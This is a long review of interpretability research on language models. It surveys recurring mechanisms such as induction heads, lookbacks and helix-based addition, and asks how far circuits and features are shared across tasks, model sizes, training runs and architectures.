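The same few mechanisms appear repeatedly in published explanations of language models, even when different groups studied different tasks. Language models may really rely on these mechanisms, or researchers may keep finding them because they study similar tasks with similar methods.

### Matching and copying

The circuit for indirect objects included induction heads, which continue the pattern A B … A with B. For example, if a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs", an induction head raises the score of "Dursley". Induction heads do this using information that previous token heads recorded in an earlier layer.

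The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so it isn't a table of common phrases. It can also lead to worse predictions, as in the opening of *Harry Potter*, where models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" after they learned to copy.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers and found that induction heads appear suddenly, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. At the same time, the models get better at *in-context learning*, which means using earlier text to predict later text. The researchers measured this by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This advantage rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there. An advantage of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct 500th token, on average, about 1.5 times the probability it gives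 the correct 50th.

One-layer models showed neither change, as expected if copying needs two heads in sequence. The researchers then altered the architecture so that a single head could also match on the previous token. With this alteration, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in models of any size. In small models without feed-forward layers, removing these heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. However, they did not remove the heads from their largest models, and they warned that the formation of induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning during training might have a common cause, such as the model first learning to combine its layers.

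Later research supports the finding that induction heads appear suddenly. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports the same jump in small transformers that learned to read labels from their input. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that the time until an induction head emerges in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length should roughly quadruple the time.

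The broader proposal has less support. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether models could learn a task from ten examples in the prompt, such as pairs of opposites. They compared induction heads with *function vector heads*, whose outputs encode the task. Adding these outputs to a run with uninformative examples can make the model do the task. In 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters, removing function vector heads hurt performance the most. Removing induction heads also seemed to hurt performance, but mainly because some heads do both jobs. When they spared the strongest function vector heads, removing induction heads from models with over a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random heads.

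Much of the disagreement comes from how in-context learning is measured. Induction heads affected the difference in loss between the 500th and 50th tokens in all but the smallest models, but that difference depends little on a model's ability to learn a task from examples.

Yin and Steinhardt also noticed that many function vector heads had started out as induction heads, and speculated that copying helps the function vector mechanism develop. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested a similar idea by discouraging copying during training. They left a token out of the training loss whenever it completed a pair that had already occurred in the text, which excluded 31.7% of all tokens. The resulting model was 66% less accurate than an ordinary one at repeating random sequences, and the sudden improvement disappeared. But on 34 tasks that require the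 model to come up with its own answer, it scored 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the prompt's examples never contained the right answer, it scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%.

So models don't seem to need a strong copying mechanism to learn other tasks from examples. But the new training weakened the induction heads without eliminating them, and the main comparison uses only one training run of each kind. The evidence that induction heads copy repeated text is still stronger than the evidence for any other recurring mechanism.

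### Moving information to the final position

A transformer predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, so anything it uses from earlier in the text has to get there. Neel Nanda describes how this works for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in his contribution to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*:

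1. At "Jordan", the model combines this name with "Michael", which came just before.
2. Feed-forward layers add facts about the person at the same position, such as "basketball" and "Chicago".
3. At "of", attention heads retrieve the fact that the question asks for, and the model outputs "basketball".

Geva and colleagues provided causal evidence in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). They found that blocking attention from the last position to the subject's name in the later layers damaged the answer. The name movers in GPT-2 small do something similar with names already in the text.

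Attention is a transformer's only way to connect two positions, so it is unsurprising that information moves between them. It is more informative that the model recalls many facts as soon as it processes the name, since it could have recalled them later, after it had computed which one was needed.

### Adding up weak contributions

Several parts of a network may each favour the right answer only slightly. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found this in *Summing Up the Facts*, which studied prompts like "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of many things associated with it. Others attend to "country" and raise the scores of many countries. The following scores are invented to show how this works:

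| | Italy | Rome | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "Colosseum" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| From "country" | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

"Colosseum" alone would give Italy and Rome equal scores, and "country" alone would give Italy and France equal scores, but Italy has the highest total when the scores are added. Some heads make both kinds of contribution, and feed-forward layers also raise the scores of answers of the right type. Claude adds 36 and 59 in a similar way, with one path computing the approximate size of the sum and another computing its last digit.

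The evidence for factual recall comes mainly from calculating how much each head adds directly to the output scores. This calculation measures direct effects reliably, but it doesn't show what would happen if a head were removed, because other heads may compensate.

### Suppressing a candidate answer

Wang and colleagues could only speculate about why two heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of the correct name. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied one of these heads on ordinary text in *Copy Suppression* (2023). If earlier layers predict a word that already occurs in the text, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the word's score. This corrects for other heads that raise the scores of copied words too much.

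An ablation that kept only this function preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. The account also helps explain why removing name movers does so little damage. Without them, the model predicts the name less strongly, so the suppressing head has less to suppress.

This evidence is unusually thorough, but it covers a single head in a small model. The term "inhibition" also refers to other mechanisms, such as the S-inhibition heads in the same model, which only change where the name movers attend.

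### Binding things to their properties

Suppose a story says that Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. To say what Carla believes is in the cup, a model has to keep track of which drink belongs to whom. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct does this with labels for order:

1. It labels each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind.
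2. It copies the labels of Carla and the cup to the position of "coffee", next to that drink's own label, "second".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, their labels also reach the final position. Attention matches them with the copies at "coffee" and retrieves the drink's label.
4. The model uses this label to find the drink again and retrieves the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a *lookback*, in which one copy of a label acts as an address and the other as a pointer to it. An induction head is simpler because it stores information about the earlier token only at the position after that token.

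To test the account, the researchers ran the model on a second story, in which Carla comes first and has tea, and patched the activations at the final position into the run on the original story. Patching after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", as expected if the word had already reached that position. But patching between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer". This is not the correct answer for either story, but the account predicts it, because the patched label means "first" and the first drink in the original story is beer.

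This result would be hard to explain if those layers contained the drink itself. However, each experiment used only 80 stories from a fixed template, all of which the model had answered correctly. The stories had only two characters, so we can't tell how the labels would work in a longer story. The researchers found a similar mechanism in two other models and in a second set of stories. They also describe a lookback for cases where one character can see the other, but they aren't sure what information it retrieves.

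### Quantities on curves

Language models often seem to store numbers as points on a curve. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represent numbers on a kind of helix. One coordinate grows with the number, while others go around circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, each step is 36°, so 36 and 59 sit at 216° and 324°. Adding these angles gives 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, where numbers ending in 5 sit. Small networks use the same rotation method for modular addition.

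Replacing the models' activations with points on the fitted helix preserved much of their ability to add, which is good evidence that they use the helix. The researchers don't know exactly how the models combine two points on it into a third.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies a different quantity, the length of the current line. Claude 3.5 Haiku can predict where to break lines in fixed-width text without visual input. It adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break and represents the total as a position on a curve. An attention head then rotates this curve relative to another that represents the line width, so that the two align when the line is nearly full. Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

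Interventions on the count changed the model's predictions in the expected way. Strings such as "@@" disrupt the count by drawing the heads' attention away from the last line break, much as an optical illusion disrupts a person's judgement of length.

### Do the explanations share a form?

Many of these explanations seem to share a pattern in which the model compares a request with information at earlier positions, selects the position that matches, moves information from it, and outputs that information as the answer.

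The circuit for indirect objects fits this pattern. Earlier heads signal which name is repeated, and the name mover heads use this signal to select the other name and copy it to the output. The lookback account fits the pattern twice, first for the drink's label and then for the drink.

The circuit for closing nested lists in Gao and colleagues' sparse model doesn't fit the pattern of selecting a position and copying an answer from it, because it compares an average over all the preceding text with a threshold. If we counted an average over everything as a kind of selection, the pattern would fit any use of attention and be uninformative.

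Even where the pattern fits, much of it follows from the architecture. An attention head always compares a query with keys and moves values, and the model always produces its answer at the last position. If the answer is somewhere in the text, almost any correct explanation will include these steps. The informative part of an explanation is its description of what the queries and keys contain. Prakash and colleagues could predict the answer "beer" because they claimed that the pointer carries an order label. They could not have predicted it from the general claim that the model selects and moves information.

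A model can also fail even after selecting and moving the right information. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models made-up grammars in which, for instance, "big" adds the ending *-or* and "many" adds *-nak*. The prompt shows that "big one zud" is *zud-or-um*, and the model must give the form for "big many wug". The right answer is *wug-or-nak*, but a model that copies the nearest example will produce *wug-or-um*. Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the right one, and three were in between.

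Yang and colleagues then replaced the activation at "many" with one from a prompt that asked for the other value. Every model tended to follow the new request when it matched a combination already in the prompt, but the Pythia models rarely did when they had to build a new combination. The researchers also found no set of five heads that accounted for most of the effect of blocking attention to the relevant words, so this ability may not have a compact circuit.

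### Counting wiring patterns

A more objective way to look for a shared form is to count patterns in attribution graphs, as biologists do with gene networks. They count how often each arrangement of three connected nodes occurs, then compare that with the count in random networks that keep each node's number of connections.

An informal analysis applied this method to 99 attribution graphs from Neuronpedia, a public website, comparing each with 1,000 randomised versions. The most over-represented pattern was the *feedforward loop*, in which A affects C both directly and through B. For example, when Claude completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas promote "Austin" both directly and through features for Texas. The loop was more common than expected in every graph, by an average of 25.7 standard deviations. Chains, in which A affects B and B affects C, were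 more common than expected in 97% of the graphs, by an average of 19.8 standard deviations.

These numbers probably exaggerate how unusual feedforward loops are. In a graph where all influence runs from earlier to later layers, any three nodes that are all connected to each other form a feedforward loop. If we chose the direction of each connection at random, only six of the eight possible arrangements would be feedforward loops, and the other two would be cycles. A fair comparison therefore has to keep cycles out of the random graphs. The analysis was meant to do this, but it also reports that cycles and two-way connections are rarer in the real graphs than in the random ones, which would be impossible if the random graphs had none.

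The size of the effect also depends strongly on the number of connections, with a correlation of 0.86. Rescaling the results removed this dependence, but the most common pattern still depended on the tool used to make the graphs. For 21 prompts, the analysis compared graphs made with cross-layer transcoders to graphs made with single-layer transcoders. Chains were narrowly the most common pattern in 13 of the cross-layer graphs, while feedforward loops were the most common in all 21 single-layer graphs.

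The pattern's function is also unclear. In gene networks, a feedforward loop can make a cell respond only to lasting signals. But an attribution graph describes a single prediction, in which nothing corresponds to a lasting signal.

### A shared workspace

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic argue that a model keeps a small set of concepts in a common format that many of its circuits can read and write. They compare this to global workspace theory in neuroscience, which says we are conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

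They find these concepts with the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer ℓ, it calculates

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the vector at position t and h_final,t′ is the last layer's vector at the same or a later position. The matrix J_ℓ describes how a small change in layer ℓ usually affects what the model says then or later, averaged over 1,000 texts. Combining it with the matrix that converts vectors to output scores gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers call the set of vectors that combine a few of these directions, usually at most 25, the *J-space*.

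In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. The direction for "soccer" was active just before the answer, and swapping it for the "rugby" direction made the model say "rugby". The researchers then split the model's representations of various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for an equally large change to the outside part.

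We would expect some of this, since the lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output. The tests of reasoning are more persuasive. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven". When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" as the model processed a Spanish text, it named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" for "hello". But it continued the text in Spanish, so this routine task must use a different representation of the language. Similarly, the character count the model uses to break lines doesn't appear in the J-space unless a task requires it.

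The architecture doesn't guarantee this. All components of a transformer share a residual stream, but each pair could use its own private code. Nanda argues that a common code is efficient. Many later computations may need the fact that Jordan played basketball, so it makes sense for all of them to read it from the same direction. He replicated the core results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and finds the evidence for some kind of working memory overwhelming. He is less convinced by the details and suspects that some may not hold in other models. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and he expects it to miss some concepts and falsely detect others.

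The comparison with the brain is more doubtful. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, are enthusiastic about the results. But in their part of the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, they note that the brain sustains its workspace through feedback loops, which a transformer mostly lacks. Information also enters the human workspace in an all-or-nothing way. Later analyses by Gurnee and colleagues found signs of this in the model, but Dehaene and Naccache don't yet consider these signs a full demonstration.

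These directions may seem to connect to unusually many parts of the model partly because of how the lens finds them. The lens averages over many contexts, so it favours directions with similar effects in all of them, and such directions would probably have many connections anyway. A fair comparison would use other directions with equally consistent effects on the output.

### How much comes from the researchers' choices?

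The models and inputs behind these explanations cover a narrow range:

| Mechanism | Models | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | GPT-2 small | Sentences from 15 templates |
| Induction heads | 34 models, with ablations only in the smaller ones | Ordinary text and repeated random tokens |
| Function vector heads | 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters | Lists of ten examples |
| Lookbacks | Three models with 14 to 405 billion parameters | Short stories with two characters |
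| Addition on a helix | Three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters | Sums of numbers below 100 |
| Line breaks | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Text of a fixed width |

Researchers no longer study only tiny models. Model size still matters, since the gap between function vector heads and induction heads grew with it, but the choice of inputs seems a bigger problem. Most of these tasks have a short prompt and a single correct token, and in several the prompt already contains the answer, so explanations of them will contain mechanisms for finding and copying text. We learn much less from these tasks about how a model plans an essay or judges an argument.

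The methods also favour certain findings. Interchange interventions between nearly identical prompts work well for tracing a piece of information from one position to another, but they miss whatever works the same way on both prompts. Studying only the cases the model gets right, as Prakash and colleagues did, makes the results cleaner but leaves out any mechanism that competes with the correct one.

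Finally, researchers are more likely to publish explanations that worked. Attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but we don't know the rate for most methods. Suppose researchers study 100 behaviours, explain 40 of them, and find copying in 30. Copying would then appear in 75% of the published explanations. But all or none of the 60 unexplained behaviours could involve it, so the true share across all 100 could be anywhere from 30% to 90%.

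A literature search wouldn't fill this gap, because much of the research is on blogs and forums and doesn't appear in academic databases (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025, *Unboxing the Black Box*). Some groups, including Redwood Research and Google DeepMind, have published their failures on these sites, but nobody has a list of the behaviours that researchers tried to explain and gave up on.

### What an unbiased sample would look like

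To get a better estimate, researchers could choose several models and draw a few hundred tokens at random from normal text and conversations, including tokens that the models predict badly. Before looking at the tokens, they would define each mechanism and the intervention that would confirm it. For example, they might count a case as induction only if blocking attention to the earlier match lowers the copied token's score by a set amount.

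Researchers would then spend the same effort on every token and report all the results, including the ones they couldn't explain. They should also try more than one method, since the choice of transcoder alone changed which wiring pattern was most common. They could mix in models with known circuits and models with random weights to find out how often they miss a mechanism or see one that isn't there.

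Parts of this already exist. McDougall and colleagues measured what their attention head does on ordinary text rather than on one task. Şahin and colleagues' figure of 31.7% is the share of tokens in a large training set that complete a pair already in the text. A model could predict these tokens by exact copying, but it doesn't necessarily do so. Many of the pairs are common phrases such as "of the", which a model could predict without looking back.

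## How far mechanisms are shared across tasks, models and training runs

Without an unbiased sample of behaviours, nobody can say how much of a language model's behaviour the recurring mechanisms account for. Researchers can still compare particular mechanisms across tasks and models, and they often present the results as evidence about *universality*, the claim that different networks learn the same features and circuits. In practice, they use the word for at least four different claims, each of which needs its own kind of measurement.

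| Claim | What researchers measure |
|---|---|
| One model reuses the same parts for different tasks | How far the tasks' circuits overlap, and which tasks suffer when the shared parts are removed |
| Different models use the same algorithm | Whether matching interventions have matching effects in each model |
| Different models learn the same features | Whether features in each model are active on the same text |
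| Different models develop mechanisms in the same order | How much training each mechanism takes to appear |

Mechanisms can be shared in one way but not another. A model could use the same attention heads for many tasks even if no other model worked that way, and two models could learn the same features but combine them differently.

### Reuse between tasks

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether the circuit for indirect objects is reused in another task. They first found the same kinds of heads in GPT-2 medium, a larger model than the one in the original study. They then gave GPT-2 medium a task with quite different grammar, in which a prompt mentions a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks what colour the pencil is.

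In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word ("John" or "pencil"), and later heads copy an earlier word to the output. The step in between differs. For indirect objects, S-inhibition heads steer the copying heads away from the repeated name, while for colours, other heads steer them towards the object in the question. Of the 32 heads that matter for at least one of the tasks, 25 (78%) matter for both. GPT-2 medium has 384 heads, so random sets of the same sizes would share about two heads.

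The model answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, although it always chose one of the three colours on offer. Its S-inhibition heads were active but didn't favour the wrong colours. Merullo and colleagues forced four heads to attend to the two wrong colours: three of the S-inhibition heads and one head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, but the researchers had used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend, which makes the gain less impressive. The effect on the copying heads is better evidence. They attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the answer roughly tripled, as the account of indirect objects predicts.

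Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, compared three tasks that are much more alike. In one, the prompt said that one person was born in February, the next in March and a third in April, and GPT-2 small had to supply the month for a fourth. The other two tasks used numerals or number words instead of months. Four heads were important in all three tasks. The table shows how far the logit difference fell when they removed each head from the circuit. The first part of a head's name is its layer.

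| Head | Apparent role | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Detects repeated words | 44% | 79% | 52% |
| 4.4 | Links neighbouring members of a sequence | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| 7.11 | Carries information about the sequence to the last position | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| 9.1 | Attends to the latest member and promotes what comes next | 35% | 28% | 43% |

A feed-forward layer mattered even more. For most prompts the model didn't predict the next item until this layer had run, and removing it lowered the logit difference by over 90%. Lan and colleagues found a similar sub-circuit in Llama-2-7B.

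However, a shared head doesn't always contribute the same thing. Head 9.1 promotes "79" and "80" when given "78", but when given "August" it promotes "eighth" and "ninth", and no months. Head 0.1 seems to respond to any repetition, which all these prompts contain, so it may have little to do with sequences.

### What a large overlap can mean

Two tasks can share parts of a network because they share a procedure, or because the network needs those parts for nearly everything. In the second case, the network may still perform the tasks in different ways, just as a car's radio and headlights both need the battery but work differently.

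When two tasks rely on the same parts of a network, those parts may carry out a procedure that only these tasks use, or the network may need them for everything. Removing the shared parts and testing an unrelated task helps distinguish these cases. The unrelated task should stay mostly intact in the first case and get worse in the second. Retesting the original two tasks can't distinguish the cases, since both tasks should get worse in either. Comparing the damage with that from removing random parts shows only that the shared parts matter more than most.

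In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied this idea to six tasks, including addition, indirect objects and multiple-choice science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They estimated how much each attention head and feed-forward layer mattered for each of 1,000 prompts per task. They defined a task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of its prompts. They then repeated this with individual feed-forward neurons.

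They measured how specific a circuit is to its task by removing it, recording the drop in accuracy on that task, and subtracting the average drop on the same task when they removed each of the other tasks' circuits instead. Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, and removing each of the other five circuits lowers it by 59 points on average. The difference is 1 point, so the addition circuit is barely specific to addition.

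| | Heads and feed-forward layers | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a typical prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 89% | 4% |
| Gap between removing a task's own circuit and removing another's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of large parts were consistent from prompt to prompt but not specific to their task, while circuits made of neurons were specific to their task but varied between prompts. A second way of estimating importance gave gaps of 5.4 and 26.8 points. In a preliminary test on one model, sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons rather than combining the strengths of both kinds of circuit.

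The gap would also be near zero if removing any of the circuits brought accuracy down to guessing, however different the circuits were. Li and Subramani partly addressed this by removing smaller sets. They took the parts that appeared for every prompt and separated those shared by two tasks from those exclusive to one. Removing the parts exclusive to a task usually damaged the other tasks about as much as that task. The exception was addition, where removing the exclusive parts took away 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

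In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to all six circuits, of which 14 were feed-forward layers and three were attention heads. One of the heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, which often means a head is idle. The other two attended to whichever words mattered for the task.

Li and Subramani argue that earlier studies of reuse didn't establish whether shared parts reflect a shared algorithm or are needed for every task. This is a fair criticism of the 78% figure, but it doesn't overturn the rest of the study by Merullo and colleagues. Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads, whereas much of the overlap in Li and Subramani's study comes from feed-forward layers. They also note that in GPT-2 small, the circuit for completing a date range with a later year shares essentially no heads with the one for identifying indirect objects, so those heads aren't needed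 for every task. And they changed what the shared heads did and correctly predicted the effect on later heads, which they couldn't have done from the overlap alone. A useful next step would be to remove the 25 shared heads and test the model on several unrelated tasks.

Two tasks can also use the same components because they need the same kind of answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that heads selected on a symbolic task also mattered for a version in ordinary language. Both versions required a "yes" or "no" answer, so the heads might weigh the evidence or just help produce the answer. The paper concludes from earlier work that reuse can occur, but that researchers shouldn't assume that it does or doesn't in a new setting.

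General-purpose parts may still be worth explaining in their own right. A model that applies the same retrieval operation to many tasks has probably learned something useful, which could help explain why it can handle new tasks. But removing such parts to stop one behaviour will probably damage others.

### The same model at different stages, sizes and seeds

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training and extracted their circuits for four simple tasks. Pythia's developers trained models of many sizes on the same data and saved 154 copies of each during training.

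The attention heads that filled a given role changed during training. In Pythia-160M, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Late in training, another head lost its role in continuing sequences just as a third took it over. The model's performance hardly changed.

To test whether the algorithm for indirect objects changed during training, the researchers measured how much each of its steps mattered at different points. For instance, they disrupted what the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers, and divided the effect by the effect of disrupting everything the name movers receive from earlier heads. A score of 80% would mean that the S-inhibition heads supply most of what the name movers use. Once the circuit had formed, the scores stayed fairly stable, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output.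 Larger models also had high scores.

This is good evidence that the known steps continued to matter, but the test could miss a second procedure that developed alongside them. The circuits also differ somewhat between model sizes. The circuit in Pythia-160M has no duplicate token heads, while the larger models' circuits do, and larger models tend to have larger circuits. The differences between model families are greater. Heads that suppress repeated words lower the right name's score in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia they help by lowering the wrong name's score.

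Models of different sizes developed the same types of attention head at similar points in training. In most of them, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and name-mover heads between 2 and 8 billion. Beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn the tasks any sooner. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn the most common patterns first, so models trained on the same data would learn in the same order.

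Chance also affects training, through the random starting values and the order of the data. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, examined nine training runs at each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters. He measured how strongly each head attended to the previous token. At every size, heads that specialised in this emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. In larger models, they emerged slightly earlier and became more specialised.

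Trott concludes that these heads appear at consistent times but in much less predictable locations. In the smallest model, the strongest such head was in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

The curves showing the growth of this attention had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same model size and 0.95 between sizes. These figures are somewhat inflated as a measure of consistency, because any two curves that rise once and level off will correlate strongly. The time of the rise is more informative, although Trott checked only 16 points in training. He also measured only where the heads attended, so we don't know whether they played the same role in the models' predictions.

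Such results raise the question of when two models have "the same" mechanism. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so we can't match mechanisms by head number. Trott suggests comparing mechanisms by what they do, where they are, when they develop, which other parts they interact with, and which region of weight space they occupy. He requires a shared function and treats the other similarities as further evidence. Induction heads are similar across models in several of these ways, which makes them unusually good candidates for a universal mechanism.

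### Other languages and architectures

*The Same but Different* reports that models use the same circuit for the same grammatical process in English and Chinese, even when one model learned only English and another only Chinese. Because those two models had no training text in common, this is stronger evidence of a shared algorithm than the comparisons within Pythia, though the study covers only two tasks. It also reports that multilingual models use additional heads and feed-forward layers when a process exists in only one of the languages, such as marking a word's grammatical form with an ending.

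*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compares a transformer, Pythia-160M, with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model. Mamba is a kind of language model that has no attention heads and instead keeps a running summary of the text, which it updates at each token. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on both models and recorded when each feature was active over a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they then found the most highly correlated Mamba feature.

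Even a random set of features would contain some good matches by chance, and two autoencoders trained on the same model don't learn identical features. The researchers therefore measured how well features matched in each case, to set a lower and an upper limit. They also compared Pythia with a copy trained from another random seed.

| What the Pythia features were compared with | Average of the best correlations |
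|---|---|
| A second autoencoder on the same model | 0.81 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.73 |
| Mamba | 0.68 |
| A random autoencoder | Almost always below 0.20 |

Changing the seed lowered the average match between features by 0.08, and changing the architecture as well lowered it by only another 0.04. Matching features also tended to occur at the same relative depth. Single neurons matched much less well, with an average of 0.29.

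Both models learned from the same text, so some of the agreement must come from the data. Almost any model of English would need a feature for the word "in", for example. Two features can also be active on the same words but have different effects on the output. Wang, Ge and colleagues add that a higher correlation doesn't always indicate a closer match in meaning, because correlation also depends on how complex the features are.

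The researchers compared one mechanism directly and found that Mamba has a circuit much like the induction circuit in transformers, although it has no attention heads. In Mamba, a component that mixes neighbouring tokens often writes information about a token into the running summary one position late, which the researchers didn't see in transformers.

### Comparing algorithms without naming them

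Most comparisons of algorithms require someone to work out at least one of them first. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva try to avoid this by treating two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. We can then compare explanations that nobody has written down by comparing the networks that fit them.

To produce such networks, they alter the parts of a network that lie outside its circuit. Since these parts don't matter for the behaviour, whatever explains the original should also explain the altered versions. To measure the distance between two networks, they test how well a linear map can convert one network's internal states into the other's, and the reverse. The comparison then works as follows:

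1. Make two versions of network A and two of network B.
2. Check whether the first version of A is closer to the other version of A than to a version of B. If so, add 1 to the total.
3. Do the same starting from B.
4. Repeat this n times and call the total s. The *congruity* of the two networks is 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If A and B use the same algorithm, a version of A should be no closer to another version of A than to B. Each check then succeeds about half the time, so the number of successful checks, s, is about equal to the number of repetitions, n, and the congruity is close to 1. If versions of A are always closer to each other than to B, and versions of B are always closer to each other than to A, s is 2n and the congruity is 0. With 100 repetitions and 190 successful checks out of 200, the congruity would be 1 − |1.9 − 1| = 0.1.

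Sun and Toneva first tested this on a task where they knew the answer. They wrote six programs that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once: four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. They turned each program into 100 transformers with different weights and architectures. Congruity was high between transformers that ran the same program. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so it also seems to reflect how similar two algorithms are.

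They then measured congruity on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium share a circuit for this task, and that Pythia models share a different one. The congruity scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. If this holds up, researchers could study Pythia-160M and apply what they learn to a model more than ten times its size.

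However, the two families also differ in their training data and design, which could make their internal states differ even if they use the same algorithm. A more demanding test would compare networks that differ almost only in their algorithm, such as the clock and pizza networks for modular addition. The method also still requires circuit analysis. To alter the language models safely, Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that other researchers had already found.

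A third experiment compared two tasks in GPT-2, predicting the next token of ordinary text and naming a word's part of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens. It was significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, and about average for articles and prepositions. The researchers had expected this because they thought brackets and full stops depend more on grammar and less on meaning.

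They also proved limits on what such a comparison can show. Let d be the distance between two networks' internal states and ε the distance between their explanations. Then

ε ≥ (d − c)/(L + 1)

where c allows for differences between the networks' outputs and for internal states that aren't linearly related to those outputs, and L is the largest factor by which a change in a circuit can be magnified in the internal states. If d is much larger than c, the explanations must differ. Similar internal states are weaker evidence, because the upper limit on ε also grows with the variety of networks that fit each explanation. With unrestricted alignment maps, almost any network fits any algorithm for its task, and the upper limit becomes useless. The method therefore depends on the same restrictions as causal abstraction.

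### General laws or particular cases

Trott uses two terms from psychology to describe the choice interpretability researchers face. *Nomothetic* research looks for general laws, and *idiographic* research describes individual cases. Olah and colleagues had already written in *Zoom In* that if universality were true in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" that would apply to every model. If it were mostly false, they would have to study a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

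The evidence favours cataloguing particular heads case by case, since a list of the heads behind a behaviour may not apply to another training run, or even to the same model later in training. Roles, algorithms and timing are more stable, at least within a family of models, and many features survive a change of architecture. But most of these comparisons keep the training data the same, so they support generalisations about networks trained on a particular body of text better than about language models as a whole. The models available to study are also a poor sample of the possible ones, since companies and laboratories built them for their own purposes.

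Networks could learn different algorithms for one task and still follow general laws. Clock and pizza networks add in different ways, but which method a network learns depends on its width and the strength of its attention, and that dependence is a regularity. The case for a catalogue rather than laws would be much stronger if repeated training runs on the same data produced the same ability through different algorithms, and nothing known beforehand predicted which. It would also be stronger if mechanisms found in older models didn't help explain newer ones.

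The best evidence for laws would be successful predictions about models that nobody has examined. For example, Muşat and colleagues' result for a simplified transformer implies how late induction heads should emerge for a given text length. Someone could test this by training ordinary language models on texts of different lengths. If models learn the most common patterns first, name movers should emerge later when sentences with repeated names are rarer in the training data. An even harder test would be to predict from a model's architecture and data which algorithm it will use, and at what depth.

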